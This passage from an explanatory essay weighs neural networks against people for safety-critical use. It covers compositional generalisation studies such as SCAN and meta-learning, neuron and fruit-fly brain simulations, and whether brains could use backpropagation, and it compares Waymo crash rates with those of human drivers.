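Lake and Baroni (2017) addressed the dispute with an experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each paired with the correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

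When they chose the test commands at random, the best network got 99.8% right. They then trained networks on every kind of command for walking, running and looking, but the only jumping command in training was "jump" itself. A person who knows "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice", but the best network got 1.2% of the new jumping commands right. In another test, the correct sequences were longer than any in training, and the best score was 20.8%.

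The networks could learn to combine "jump" with other words given enough examples. After being trained on 32 different combinations, one network got 88.4% of the others right. But even successful networks made odd mistakes. One that had learned "turn left" as a separate command could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, a different type, later did better on SCAN, but their errors were still unsystematic.

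These networks are long out of date, but the difference between 99.8% and 1.2% is still a reason for caution about how developers usually test. They hold back a random sample of their data, which contains the same kinds of combination as the training set. A high score on that sample is weak evidence of how a network will handle combinations missing from both.

### Training on 100,000 small languages

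Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They compared a network with people on a task that used invented words and rows of coloured circles.

In one version, "dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three other words changed the colours around them:

- "Fep" repeated the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" meant red, red, red.
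- "Blicket" put the first colour on both sides of the second, so "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swapped whatever came before it with whatever came after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red.

To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one works out that "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green, and then puts blue in front. Participants had to infer all this from 14 examples, which stayed on the screen while they answered ten new instructions. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN.

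The network had about 1.4 million weights and a standard modern design, the transformer, with no added machinery for symbols. Its training was unusual, however:

1. A program invented a small language at random, with four words for colours and three that rearranged or repeated them.
2. It produced a set of examples in that language and some new instructions.
3. The network received the examples and one instruction as a single string, and answered with a row of colours.
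4. Training adjusted the weights to bring the answer closer to a target, then moved on to another language.

Lake and Baroni trained their network on 100,000 such languages. A word could mean red in one language and "repeat three times" in the next, so memorising meanings didn't help, and the network had to learn to work them out from examples in each language. They call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. They fixed the weights before the test, so the network could learn the test language only from the examples in its input.

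| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one colour for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network also tended to do worse on the instructions that people found hard. This similarity is less remarkable because Lake and Baroni deliberately included some wrong targets in the training, with the same kinds of errors that people had made and about as often. The network's success with the new language is therefore more informative than its human-like mistakes. The most successful version got every instruction right when it gave its best answer to each one instead of a randomly sampled answer.

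People managed the task in an average of 23 minutes, without practising on 100,000 similar languages. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that children don't learn this way, but suggest that they too may become more systematic through years of practice. If so, training could explain why people are systematic, and the claim in step 4 that this is an accident would be wrong. That explanation works only if the training reliably produces the ability.

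### Where the trained network failed

On SCAN, meta-learning reduced the error rate for "jump" from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the network still failed every time on SCAN's longer sequences, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in a similar test. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, but that meta-learning alone won't enable a standard network to handle tasks unlike them.

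The test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined the 200 small languages that Lake and Baroni had held back to test the network. Of these, 179 used a combination of rules that had already appeared in training, if one ignores which word had which meaning. Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on each instruction, and in the worst language it got only 41% right. But they appear to have used the version trained to make human-like mistakes, so some of the errors may be ones it had learned to make.

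Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided this problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the language and examples from the human experiment and generated 100 new instructions at random. They tested each instruction with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 instructions right under all the assignments, 24 under some and 25 under none. One instruction they examined closely had a second possible reading, so ambiguity may account for some of the failures.

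It can't explain why the colours mattered. The network followed that instruction correctly 62% of the time when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green, and 16% when it was yellow. A system that had learned the rule would treat all colours alike.

The network also struggled with rules slightly outside its training, in which answers were two to eight colours long. It could learn a word meaning "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", although its training included lengths three and five. They didn't test people on these rules, but it is hard to imagine an adult who understands three and five repetitions but not four.

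Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even perfect answers wouldn't have met the original challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that a network could behave systematically, and asked what would explain it. A list of four sentences can be complete without anything in the list explaining why. This matters to an inspector because an explanation is a better guide to untested cases than a list of successes, which is also why a formula was more useful than Centaur.

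### Large language models since 2025

Large language models have been trained on far more combinations of words than any of these small networks. In Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests, GPT-4 got only 58% right on their task. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a visual version. In one of their puzzles, L-shaped objects move down, green objects flip over, and objects near a certain grey shape grow upwards. The model gets examples of each rule alone and of two rules together, and must then work out what happens to a green L near the grey shape.

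A network with 5.7 million weights, meta-trained on about 83,000 such puzzles, did much better than o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. That training gave the small network an advantage, and companies have since replaced all three language models with stronger ones. Still, the result shows that a broadly trained model could lack a skill that a much smaller network had learned from training on the task.

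Two groups have looked inside language models for a record of who did what to whom, the difference between Fodor and Pylyshyn's two sentences. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined four models. People judge sentences similar when the same person does the same thing to the same victim, but the models' internal representations were similar mainly when the sentences had the same grammatical form. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, still reliably captured who did what.

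*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) presents much stronger evidence of structure. The study, which Smolensky co-wrote, tests whether networks develop his tensor products by themselves. The researchers trained a tensor-product formula to imitate a network's internal vectors, then replaced the network's vectors with the formula's. The network's behaviour hardly changed. The substitution worked for small networks of three designs and for seven large language models, one of which the researchers studied in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

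They could also edit the vectors. After a model had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" to the other role, and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for new pairings of words and roles. Even when its training sentences never had "scientist" as their subject, it could predict the network's vectors for sentences that did. So the network must combine words and roles in a regular way, because if it used a separate code for each pair, the formula couldn't have predicted the vectors for pairs missing from its training sentences.

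These results count against the view that networks handle both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentences only by accident. If such different networks all develop roles and fillers, something about learning these tasks probably favours that structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn might still say that the networks succeed because they have learned to implement symbols. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile the two traditions.

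Lake and Baroni think they have met the challenge, but Woydt and colleagues, and Goodale and Mascarenhas, think it hasn't been met. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports Lake and Baroni by finding that another meta-trained network could combine colours and animals in new ways, much as people do.

Others treat it mainly as an engineering problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) call it a major challenge and report that models trained to imitate correct answers relied too heavily on common combinations, and that rewarding models for the final result worked better. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that two fairly small language models became better at predicting the output of computer programs when their training included examples of equivalent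 combinations.

### Dependably or only often?

Pilots practise engine failures, strong crosswinds and diversions to other airports, and may one day face all of these together at an airport they have never visited. No examiner can test every combination, because thirty conditions give 142,506 different sets of five, even ignoring their order. We trust pilots partly because we expect them to combine what they learned separately.

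If a network were systematic, its developers could show that the training data cover each condition, test a sample of combinations and reasonably expect the network to handle the rest. Without systematicity, covering all thirty conditions gives much weaker evidence about how the network will handle the 142,506 sets. This is a problem for EASA's learning assurance, which relies heavily on such coverage.

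The success rates reported in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) give an estimate of how much combining familiar parts lowers performance. The researchers tested two small language models on web tasks built from such parts, with 100 tasks of each size. As the number of parts rose from three to eight, the success rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 85% to 19%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 97% to 46%.

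Longer tasks naturally offer more chances to fail. If the parts were equally difficult and the model failed on each one independently, a success rate s on three parts would become

s^(8/3)

on eight. For Qwen3-8B that is about 65%, and for GPT-4o-mini about 92%. Both did far worse, so most of the decline came from having the parts together, and a developer who had tested the parts separately would have badly overestimated the models. With a method the researchers developed, the scores on eight parts rose to 61% and 88%, close to what the calculation predicts, so this weakness may be largely curable.

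People also make mistakes when they combine known parts. In Lake and Baroni's experiment, they got about one answer in five wrong, even though they could see the examples and the researchers had excluded five of the thirty recruits for failing attention checks. But many of their mistakes followed patterns that researchers could describe, and a trained pilot has practised with the relevant parts for years. An inspector would find it much harder to anticipate a failure that depends on whether a circle is yellow or green.

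In tests so far, networks have often handled new combinations, sometimes very well, but not dependably. Most of the tests used small or older models, so they may understate what the best current ones can do. McCoy and colleagues' method might eventually provide the evidence an inspector needs, because if a network can be shown to represent roles and fillers separately, there is some reason to expect it to handle untested pairs. But so far, they have shown that a formula can replace a network's vectors with little change in behaviour on the tasks tested. In a safety-critical role, the cases where behaviour does change could include a combination that causes an accident.

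## From real neurons to a simulated fly brain

Besides testing networks against people, we can study how alike they are by asking whether the brain is a neural network in the engineer's sense. The name suggests that the brain is one, and the inventors of the first artificial units meant them as models of nerve cells.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the fact that a neuron (nerve cell) either fires or doesn't. In each time step, their model neuron adds up its inputs, some positive and some negative, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two positive inputs and a threshold of two, it fires only when both inputs are active, which is the logical AND. With a threshold of one, it computes OR. McCulloch and Pitts showed that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, some network of these model neurons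 behaves as the expression describes. Modern artificial neurons still add up weighted inputs but usually replace the threshold with a smooth curve, which lets training adjust the weights gradually.

McCulloch and Pitts also found that many assumptions about neurons were interchangeable. For every net built on one of these assumptions, there is a net built on another that gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. So a net could reproduce what a brain does without working the way the brain's cells do.

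### What a living neuron adds

Real neurons send all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, but they are much more complicated than the 1943 unit. A neuron receives signals at thousands of junctions, called synapses, along branching fibres called dendrites. The artificial unit's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, while a living neuron's output also depends on where on the dendrites the signals arrive and in what order.

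One reason is the NMDA receptor, a protein at many synapses that passes more current when the voltage around it is already high. Two neighbouring synapses can therefore have a larger combined effect than two distant ones. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so an earlier signal changes the effect of a later one. Chemicals called neuromodulators also change how a neuron responds to the same input, for example when an animal is hungry or alert.

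These features let one neuron do things that one artificial unit can't. Suppose a unit with input weights a and b and threshold θ has to fire when either input is active, but not when both are. The threshold must be above zero so that the unit stays silent without input. To fire for each input alone, the unit needs a ≥ θ and b ≥ θ. But then a + b ≥ 2θ, which is more than θ, so it also fires for both. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments suggesting that a single dendrite can solve this problem. Certain calcium channels make the dendrite respond most strongly to a signal that just reaches its threshold, and less to a stronger one.

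### Imitating one cortical cell

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to find out how large a network it takes to do the work of one rat pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They used a detailed computer simulation of the cell that reproduces the shape of its dendrites and the many kinds of channel through which current flows. After sending random spikes to synapses all over the simulated cell and recording its voltage and its own spikes, they trained networks to predict that output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input.

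They first tried the method on a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. The first network to fit the pyramidal cell well had seven layers of 128 units each and applied the same weights at successive moments in time. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it didn't, this network gave the first a higher score 99.1% of the time.

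That figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because a cell that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. A network that wrongly predicted a spike in only 0.2% of those silent milliseconds would produce about two false spikes for each real one, although some of these might be real spikes predicted a few milliseconds early or late.

Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units could fit this cell equally well, so most of the need for depth came from this one type of receptor. The depth required also depended on the size of the cell. A network modelling a single branch with nine synapses needed only four hidden units, even with the branch's NMDA receptors in place.

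The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the network needs five to eight layers and still worked well on inputs far outside its training distribution. The researchers' institute, ELSC, put the size at 600 to 900 artificial units in *In the Spotlight*. Human cells may need larger networks, since *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size predict simulated human cells less accurately than rat cells.

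The researchers warned that several hundred units per neuron was an upper limit, because a smaller network might exist that their training hadn't found. Their network had about 10 million adjustable weights. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) matched it with about 50,000, using a network whose internal memories fade over time, as a neuron's voltage does. A version that first added up neighbouring synapses, as a dendrite does, needed only about 8,000. The size of the network therefore depends on both how complicated the cell is and how well the network's design suits it.

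These studies indicate that a network can very closely model a neuron, or at least the best simulation we have of one. They also indicate that one artificial unit is not equivalent to one neuron, so we learn very little about how a language model compares with a brain by counting the units in one and the neurons in the other. The two also learn differently. According to Beniaguev and colleagues, a real cell would learn only by changing the first layer of its equivalent network, which represents the synapses. The later layers represent the cell's fixed machinery, whereas an engineer training a network can change every layer.

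### Simulating the fruit fly's brain

A map of every neuron in a brain and the synapses between them is called a connectome. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the connectome of an adult fruit fly to simulate its central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave all the neurons the same simple design, close to the model neuron that a single hidden unit could imitate. Two equations describe each one:

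20 dv/dt = g − (v + 52)

5 dg/dt = −g

Here v is the cell's voltage in millivolts, g is the input it has recently received and t is time in milliseconds. Without input, the voltage settles at −52. If it reaches −45, the cell fires and its voltage returns to −52. When a cell fires, g in each receiving cell rises by 0.275 for every synapse between them if the sender's chemical signal excites, or falls by the same amount if it inhibits.

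Solving the equations shows that a single spike through one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts. A resting cell must rise by 7 millivolts to fire, so it needs spikes through about 160 synapses at once, or repeated spikes that raise the voltage faster than it leaks away. The only free parameter was the strength of one synapse, set at 0.275. The other constants came from earlier work, and the researchers didn't train the model on any behaviour.

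The simulation still predicted parts of two behaviours. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing cells, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, that neuron fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the actual wiring.

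In the largest test, researchers genetically altered neurons in living flies so that light would switch them on. The model predicted that 11 of the 106 types of neuron tested would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also did, which the model had not predicted.

For the second behaviour, the simulation identified the main neurons already known to make a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensing cells connect to one of these neurons, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the neuron strongly, which would have been hard to guess from the number of synapses alone. Recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction.

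Laboratory results agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test. They point out that the figure falls to 84% without the large screen, because most neurons in the screen had no effect on the proboscis. Someone who predicted "no effect" for all 106 neuron types in the screen would have been right about 92 (87%), while the model was right about 101. The model found 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with one false alarm, which is better evidence than the overall percentage.

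The strongest result was an unexpected prediction about a group of taste cells that respond to salt, among other things. Earlier work had linked these cells to attraction. The model predicted that they would discourage feeding, but not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, long-range chemical signals and internal states such as hunger. It also assumes that every neuron is silent until something excites it, which explains one of its failures. In a living fly, a neuron can trigger a movement by silencing another neuron that was holding the movement back, but in the simulation that second neuron is already silent. Another failure involved a neuron that probably works partly by releasing chemicals called neuropeptides.

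A simple unit was good enough for a fly neuron when a rat neuron needed hundreds, partly because the animals differ and partly because the researchers were asking different questions. Beniaguev and colleagues wanted to predict the timing of every spike. Shiu and colleagues mainly wanted to know which neurons become active and which behaviour follows, and they didn't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. A network can therefore match a brain's computation at one level of detail but not at a finer one.

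### A fly body and a worm's brain

In 2025, Pugliese and colleagues extended the simulation by activating simulated neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, to predict what each one does. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of the fly's whole nervous system. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that behaviour has a central controller, because local circuits control much of it. If so, even a perfect simulation of the brain would explain only part of what a fly does.

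In March 2026, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported a bigger claim by a company, Eon Systems, that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, helped build the system. In the company's video, the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes the project as an integration of existing brain and body models. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands to its body, but the simulation used a small number of output neurons to control steering, speed, grooming and feeding. The team set by hand how strongly each of these affected movement. Separate controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies, then moved the legs. Signals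 from the simulated eyes reached the brain but had so little effect on behaviour that the team called them "decorative". Eon Systems also wrote that its results don't prove that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately absurd example to show how little realistic movement proves. They put a simulated brain of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, in control of a virtual fly's body. They randomly connected 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one. Only the artificial network had learned anything, and the researchers think a randomly connected brain would have worked just as well.

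A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* read it mainly as a response to Eon, whose representatives had spoken of "brain uploading". The journal's editors found the evidence for the paper's basic claim solid, but wanted more analysis. The paper's experiment does not undermine the 2024 study, whose researchers did no training and showed that their results disappeared when they shuffled the connections. Eon's account includes no similar test of its walking fly.

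### Could a brain use backpropagation?

The weights in the 2024 fly simulation came from a fully developed brain, so the simulation can't show how brains learn. Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation. A [2019] review, *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, calls it an open question how a brain could implement this algorithm.

The difficulty appears even in a chain of two connections. An input of 1 passes through a weight w₁ = 0.5 to a hidden unit, and from there through a weight w₂ = 2 to the output. To keep the sums simple, the units have no activation function. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If it should have been 1.5, the error is 0.5. Backpropagation calculates how much a small change in each weight would reduce the error:

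change in w₂ = step size × error × hidden activity = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

change in w₁ = step size × error × w₂ × input = 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.1

The new output is 0.6 × 2.025 ≈ 1.22, which is closer to the target. But the change in w₁ depends on the value of w₂. A computer program can look that value up, but in a brain w₂ would be the strength of a different synapse, further along the path, and nobody knows how that information could reach the first synapse. Spikes normally travel in only one direction along a neuron's output fibre, so the error would need a separate route back, with connections of exactly the same strengths as those going forward.

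The strengths may not have to match. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that networks can learn when the error returns through fixed, random connections, a method called feedback alignment. Suppose we replace w₂ in the second formula with −1, which has the wrong sign. The first step makes the output worse, about 0.91. But if training continues in small enough steps, w₁ becomes negative, and then the forward weight w₂ adapts to the feedback by becoming negative too, until the output reaches 1.5 with w₁ ≈ −2.35 and w₂ ≈ −0.64. Feedback alignment works well on simple tasks, but Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that it did far worse than backpropagation on large collections of photographs.

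Another problem is how a neuron could distinguish an error signal from ordinary input. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, suggest that the neuron's branches keep the two separate. In their model, as in pyramidal cells, sensory information and feedback from higher areas arrive in different compartments. This allows different layers to coordinate their changes, and the model learned to classify images better than a network with one layer. In a third proposal, predictive coding, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, and some neurons signal the difference. Each synapse could then learn from nearby errors, and under certain conditions the changes approximate those of backpropagation.

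These models show that something like backpropagation is possible with cells that resemble neurons, but not that brains use it. The weak conclusion, that being learned and opaque doesn't by itself rule a system out of a safety-critical role, doesn't depend on whether brains use it, because people learn either way. The mechanism matters more to anyone who expects a network to learn the same lesson as a person from the same experience.

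### How much people and language models learn from

Language models need far more data than people do, which is one sign that the two learn differently. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model on which Centaur is based, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3.1 was therefore trained on more than 100,000 times as much language.

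The comparison is unfair in some ways. Children also see, touch and act, and other people respond to what they say. They start with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a network usually starts with random weights. A language model also learns far more facts, and more languages, than any child. Small networks trained within the BabyLM limit have learned a good deal of English grammar, so part of the difference in data reflects how much companies want their models to know rather than the minimum a network needs to learn from.

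Still, two systems that used such different amounts of data probably didn't learn in the same way. The difference matters most for safety when examples are rare. A pilot who has never experienced a particular failure can learn the procedure for it from a short briefing. A language model can also follow a new instruction without retraining, but it learned to do so from an enormous number of examples. An inspector can't assume that one briefing prepares the model as well as it prepares a pilot. Lake and Baroni's network likewise needed far more practice than people did to reach a similar score.

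### Whether a brain model makes a language model brain-like

If researchers eventually built a network that reproduced a human brain in every detail that affects behaviour, it would show that one particular network computes as people do. It wouldn't show that a language model does, just as an accurate weather simulation doesn't show that a payroll program written in the same programming language models the weather. The fly simulation got its connections from images of a fly's brain, while a language model gets its weights from text.

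A copied brain and a language model would also give an inspector very different evidence. There would be some reason to put a faithful copy of an experienced pilot's brain in the same reference class as human pilots, because it should succeed and fail where that pilot does. But the copy would have to reproduce tiredness and fear, which cause many of the errors that matter in a cockpit, and the fly simulation leaves out internal states of this kind. Even a perfect copy of the pilot's brain would give no reason to put a language model in that class.

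## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

A machine that works nothing like a brain could still earn a place on the road if it had a long accident record that was better than ours. To judge that, we need to know how reliable human drivers are. Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, estimated this from a few round numbers. About one person dies in traffic for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, the number of decisions for each death is

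100,000,000 × 100 = 10,000,000,000.

A driver therefore makes a fatal mistake about once in ten billion decisions. Vance gave this as a reliability of 99.999999999%, which has one nine too many. One error in ten billion is 0.00000001%, so the reliability is 99.99999999%.

The figure for flying contains the same error. Vance assumed 40 million commercial flights a year, a handful of fatal crashes, and 100 chances per flight for the pilot to cause one. With four crashes a year, pilots would make one fatal mistake in a billion chances, which is a success rate of 99.9999999%, one nine fewer than Vance gives.

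The slips hardly affect the argument. Vance compared drivers with a text model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had made about 99.997% reliable, or wrong about once in 33,000 times. On these numbers, drivers are about 300,000 times more reliable than the model. Vance thought this gap explained why driverless cars had lagged behind other uses of AI, since developers usually score a model on its average performance, but a car has to match people's worst-case performance.

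### Decisions and forgiving roads

The estimate depends on the figure of 100 decisions per mile, which is a guess, and on an assumption that every wrong decision kills someone. Without that assumption, the rate of wrong decisions is

deaths per mile / (decisions per mile × share of wrong decisions that kill).

| Decisions per mile | Share of wrong decisions that kill | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
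| 10 | all | one in 1 billion |
| 100 | all | one in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | all | one in 100 billion |
| 100 | one in 1,000 | one in 10 million |
| 100 | one in 300,000 | one in 33,000 |

In the last row, the human driver is no more reliable than Redwood's text model. Nobody knows the true share of bad decisions that lead to a fatal crash, but it must be small. Most bad decisions don't lead to a crash at all, and among drivers in crashes that police recorded in four American cities, only about one in 184 was in a crash that killed anyone.

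Several of Vance's readers made this point. One wrote that drivers make far more than 100 decisions per mile and can correct most of the wrong ones with the next decision. Another remembered reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes. If that is right, pilots make about 15 errors on a 90-minute flight and about 600 million a year across Vance's 40 million flights, and somebody catches nearly all of them in time.

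Other readers gave some of the credit to the engineers who designed the roads and vehicles. One described tests in which people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more often, because it was easier to make an extreme movement by accident. Another argued that everyday jobs have evolved around human mistakes, so a machine that makes different mistakes will cause trouble even if it makes fewer.

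A machine can also correct its own mistakes. If a car's camera takes ten pictures a second, it takes 1,200 in a mile at 30 mph, and misreading one rarely matters if the car reads the next one correctly. So a model's accuracy on single items and a driver's death rate measure quite different things, and it makes more sense to compare people and cars by the mile. In 2022 Vance wrote that Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, hadn't been deployed at large scale. Waymo now has about 4,000 cars and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

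### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The cars drove 49.957 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. People drove 221,992 million miles in the same areas and had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements, which count each driver in a crash separately. Per million miles, the rates are

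Waymo: 64 / 49.957 = 1.28

people: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06.

The ratio is 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

To see how much of this could be luck, we can treat the crashes as independent, rare events. A count of such events typically varies by about its own square root, so 64 crashes could easily have been 56 or 72. The human count is so large that its variation hardly matters. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is then

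0.315 × e^(±1.96/√64), or 0.25 to 0.40.

Teoh and colleagues give the same interval. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%, but the interval doesn't account for mistakes in deciding which crashes to count.

### Which crashes count

Companies must report their automated cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Until June 2025 they had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers report much less. The police received no report of more than half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those that injured someone.

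Teoh and colleagues therefore had to filter the companies' reports:

1. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 incidents.
2. They dropped 241 incidents that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or had no usable description. That left 736.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.
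4. Of these, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

The result depends on the third step. Before that step, the data contained 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos. Counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, but the comparison would be unfair because the police figures for human drivers leave out most minor scrapes. Counting only the 25 incidents marked "yes" would give 0.50, which is 88% below the human rate. The researchers also counted the "maybe" cases, which made the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

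They would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 serious crashes for Waymo's true rate to equal the human rate. A rough check is possible because they noted signs of police involvement in 16% of the incidents they had judged too minor to report. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, about 49 more crashes might belong in the count. The total would then be 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

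### Differences between cities

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The IIHS press release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the sample in Austin was small. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 1.9 crashes there, and it had two. One fewer crash would have changed the result from 4% above the human rate to 48% below it, so we can learn almost nothing from the Austin result.

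In San Francisco, the interval based on 25 crashes runs from 4% to 56% below the human rate, which only just excludes no difference. Waymo's rate there was not much higher than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, but the human rate was unusually low. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that this may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes get reported to the police. Geography probably matters too, because the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, and crashes are generally more frequent on dense city streets.

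### The company's own figures

Waymo's published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), this was still the latest total in late October, and the company was adding about 50 million miles each quarter. The rates below are Waymo's, per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
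|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo stands to gain from these results, but anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and the company has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The IIHS study found a similar reduction in injury crashes, of 81%.

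Despite that agreement, the benchmarks differ greatly. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but the figure in the IIHS study is 1.27. This is partly because Waymo divides the police figures by 0.68, which raises them by 47%, to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. In Phoenix, this adjustment accounts for the whole difference, because it would raise the IIHS figure from 1.33 to 1.96, and Waymo uses 1.95.

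In San Francisco, the same correction raises the figure only from 1.27 to 1.87. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This weighting is a sensible way to compare drivers on the same streets, but it has a large effect. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS figures, which cover an earlier period, imply 76% fewer.

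Waymo's advantage also varies greatly with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the human benchmark, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's 182 injury crashes, but only about a sixth of the number expected from human drivers.

Mostly, other drivers run into the Waymo. In the IIHS data, this happened in 13 of the 15 rear-end crashes between two vehicles. One might suspect that the cars provoke these collisions by braking oddly, but other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit people. (With only 13 crashes, the interval just includes the human rate.)

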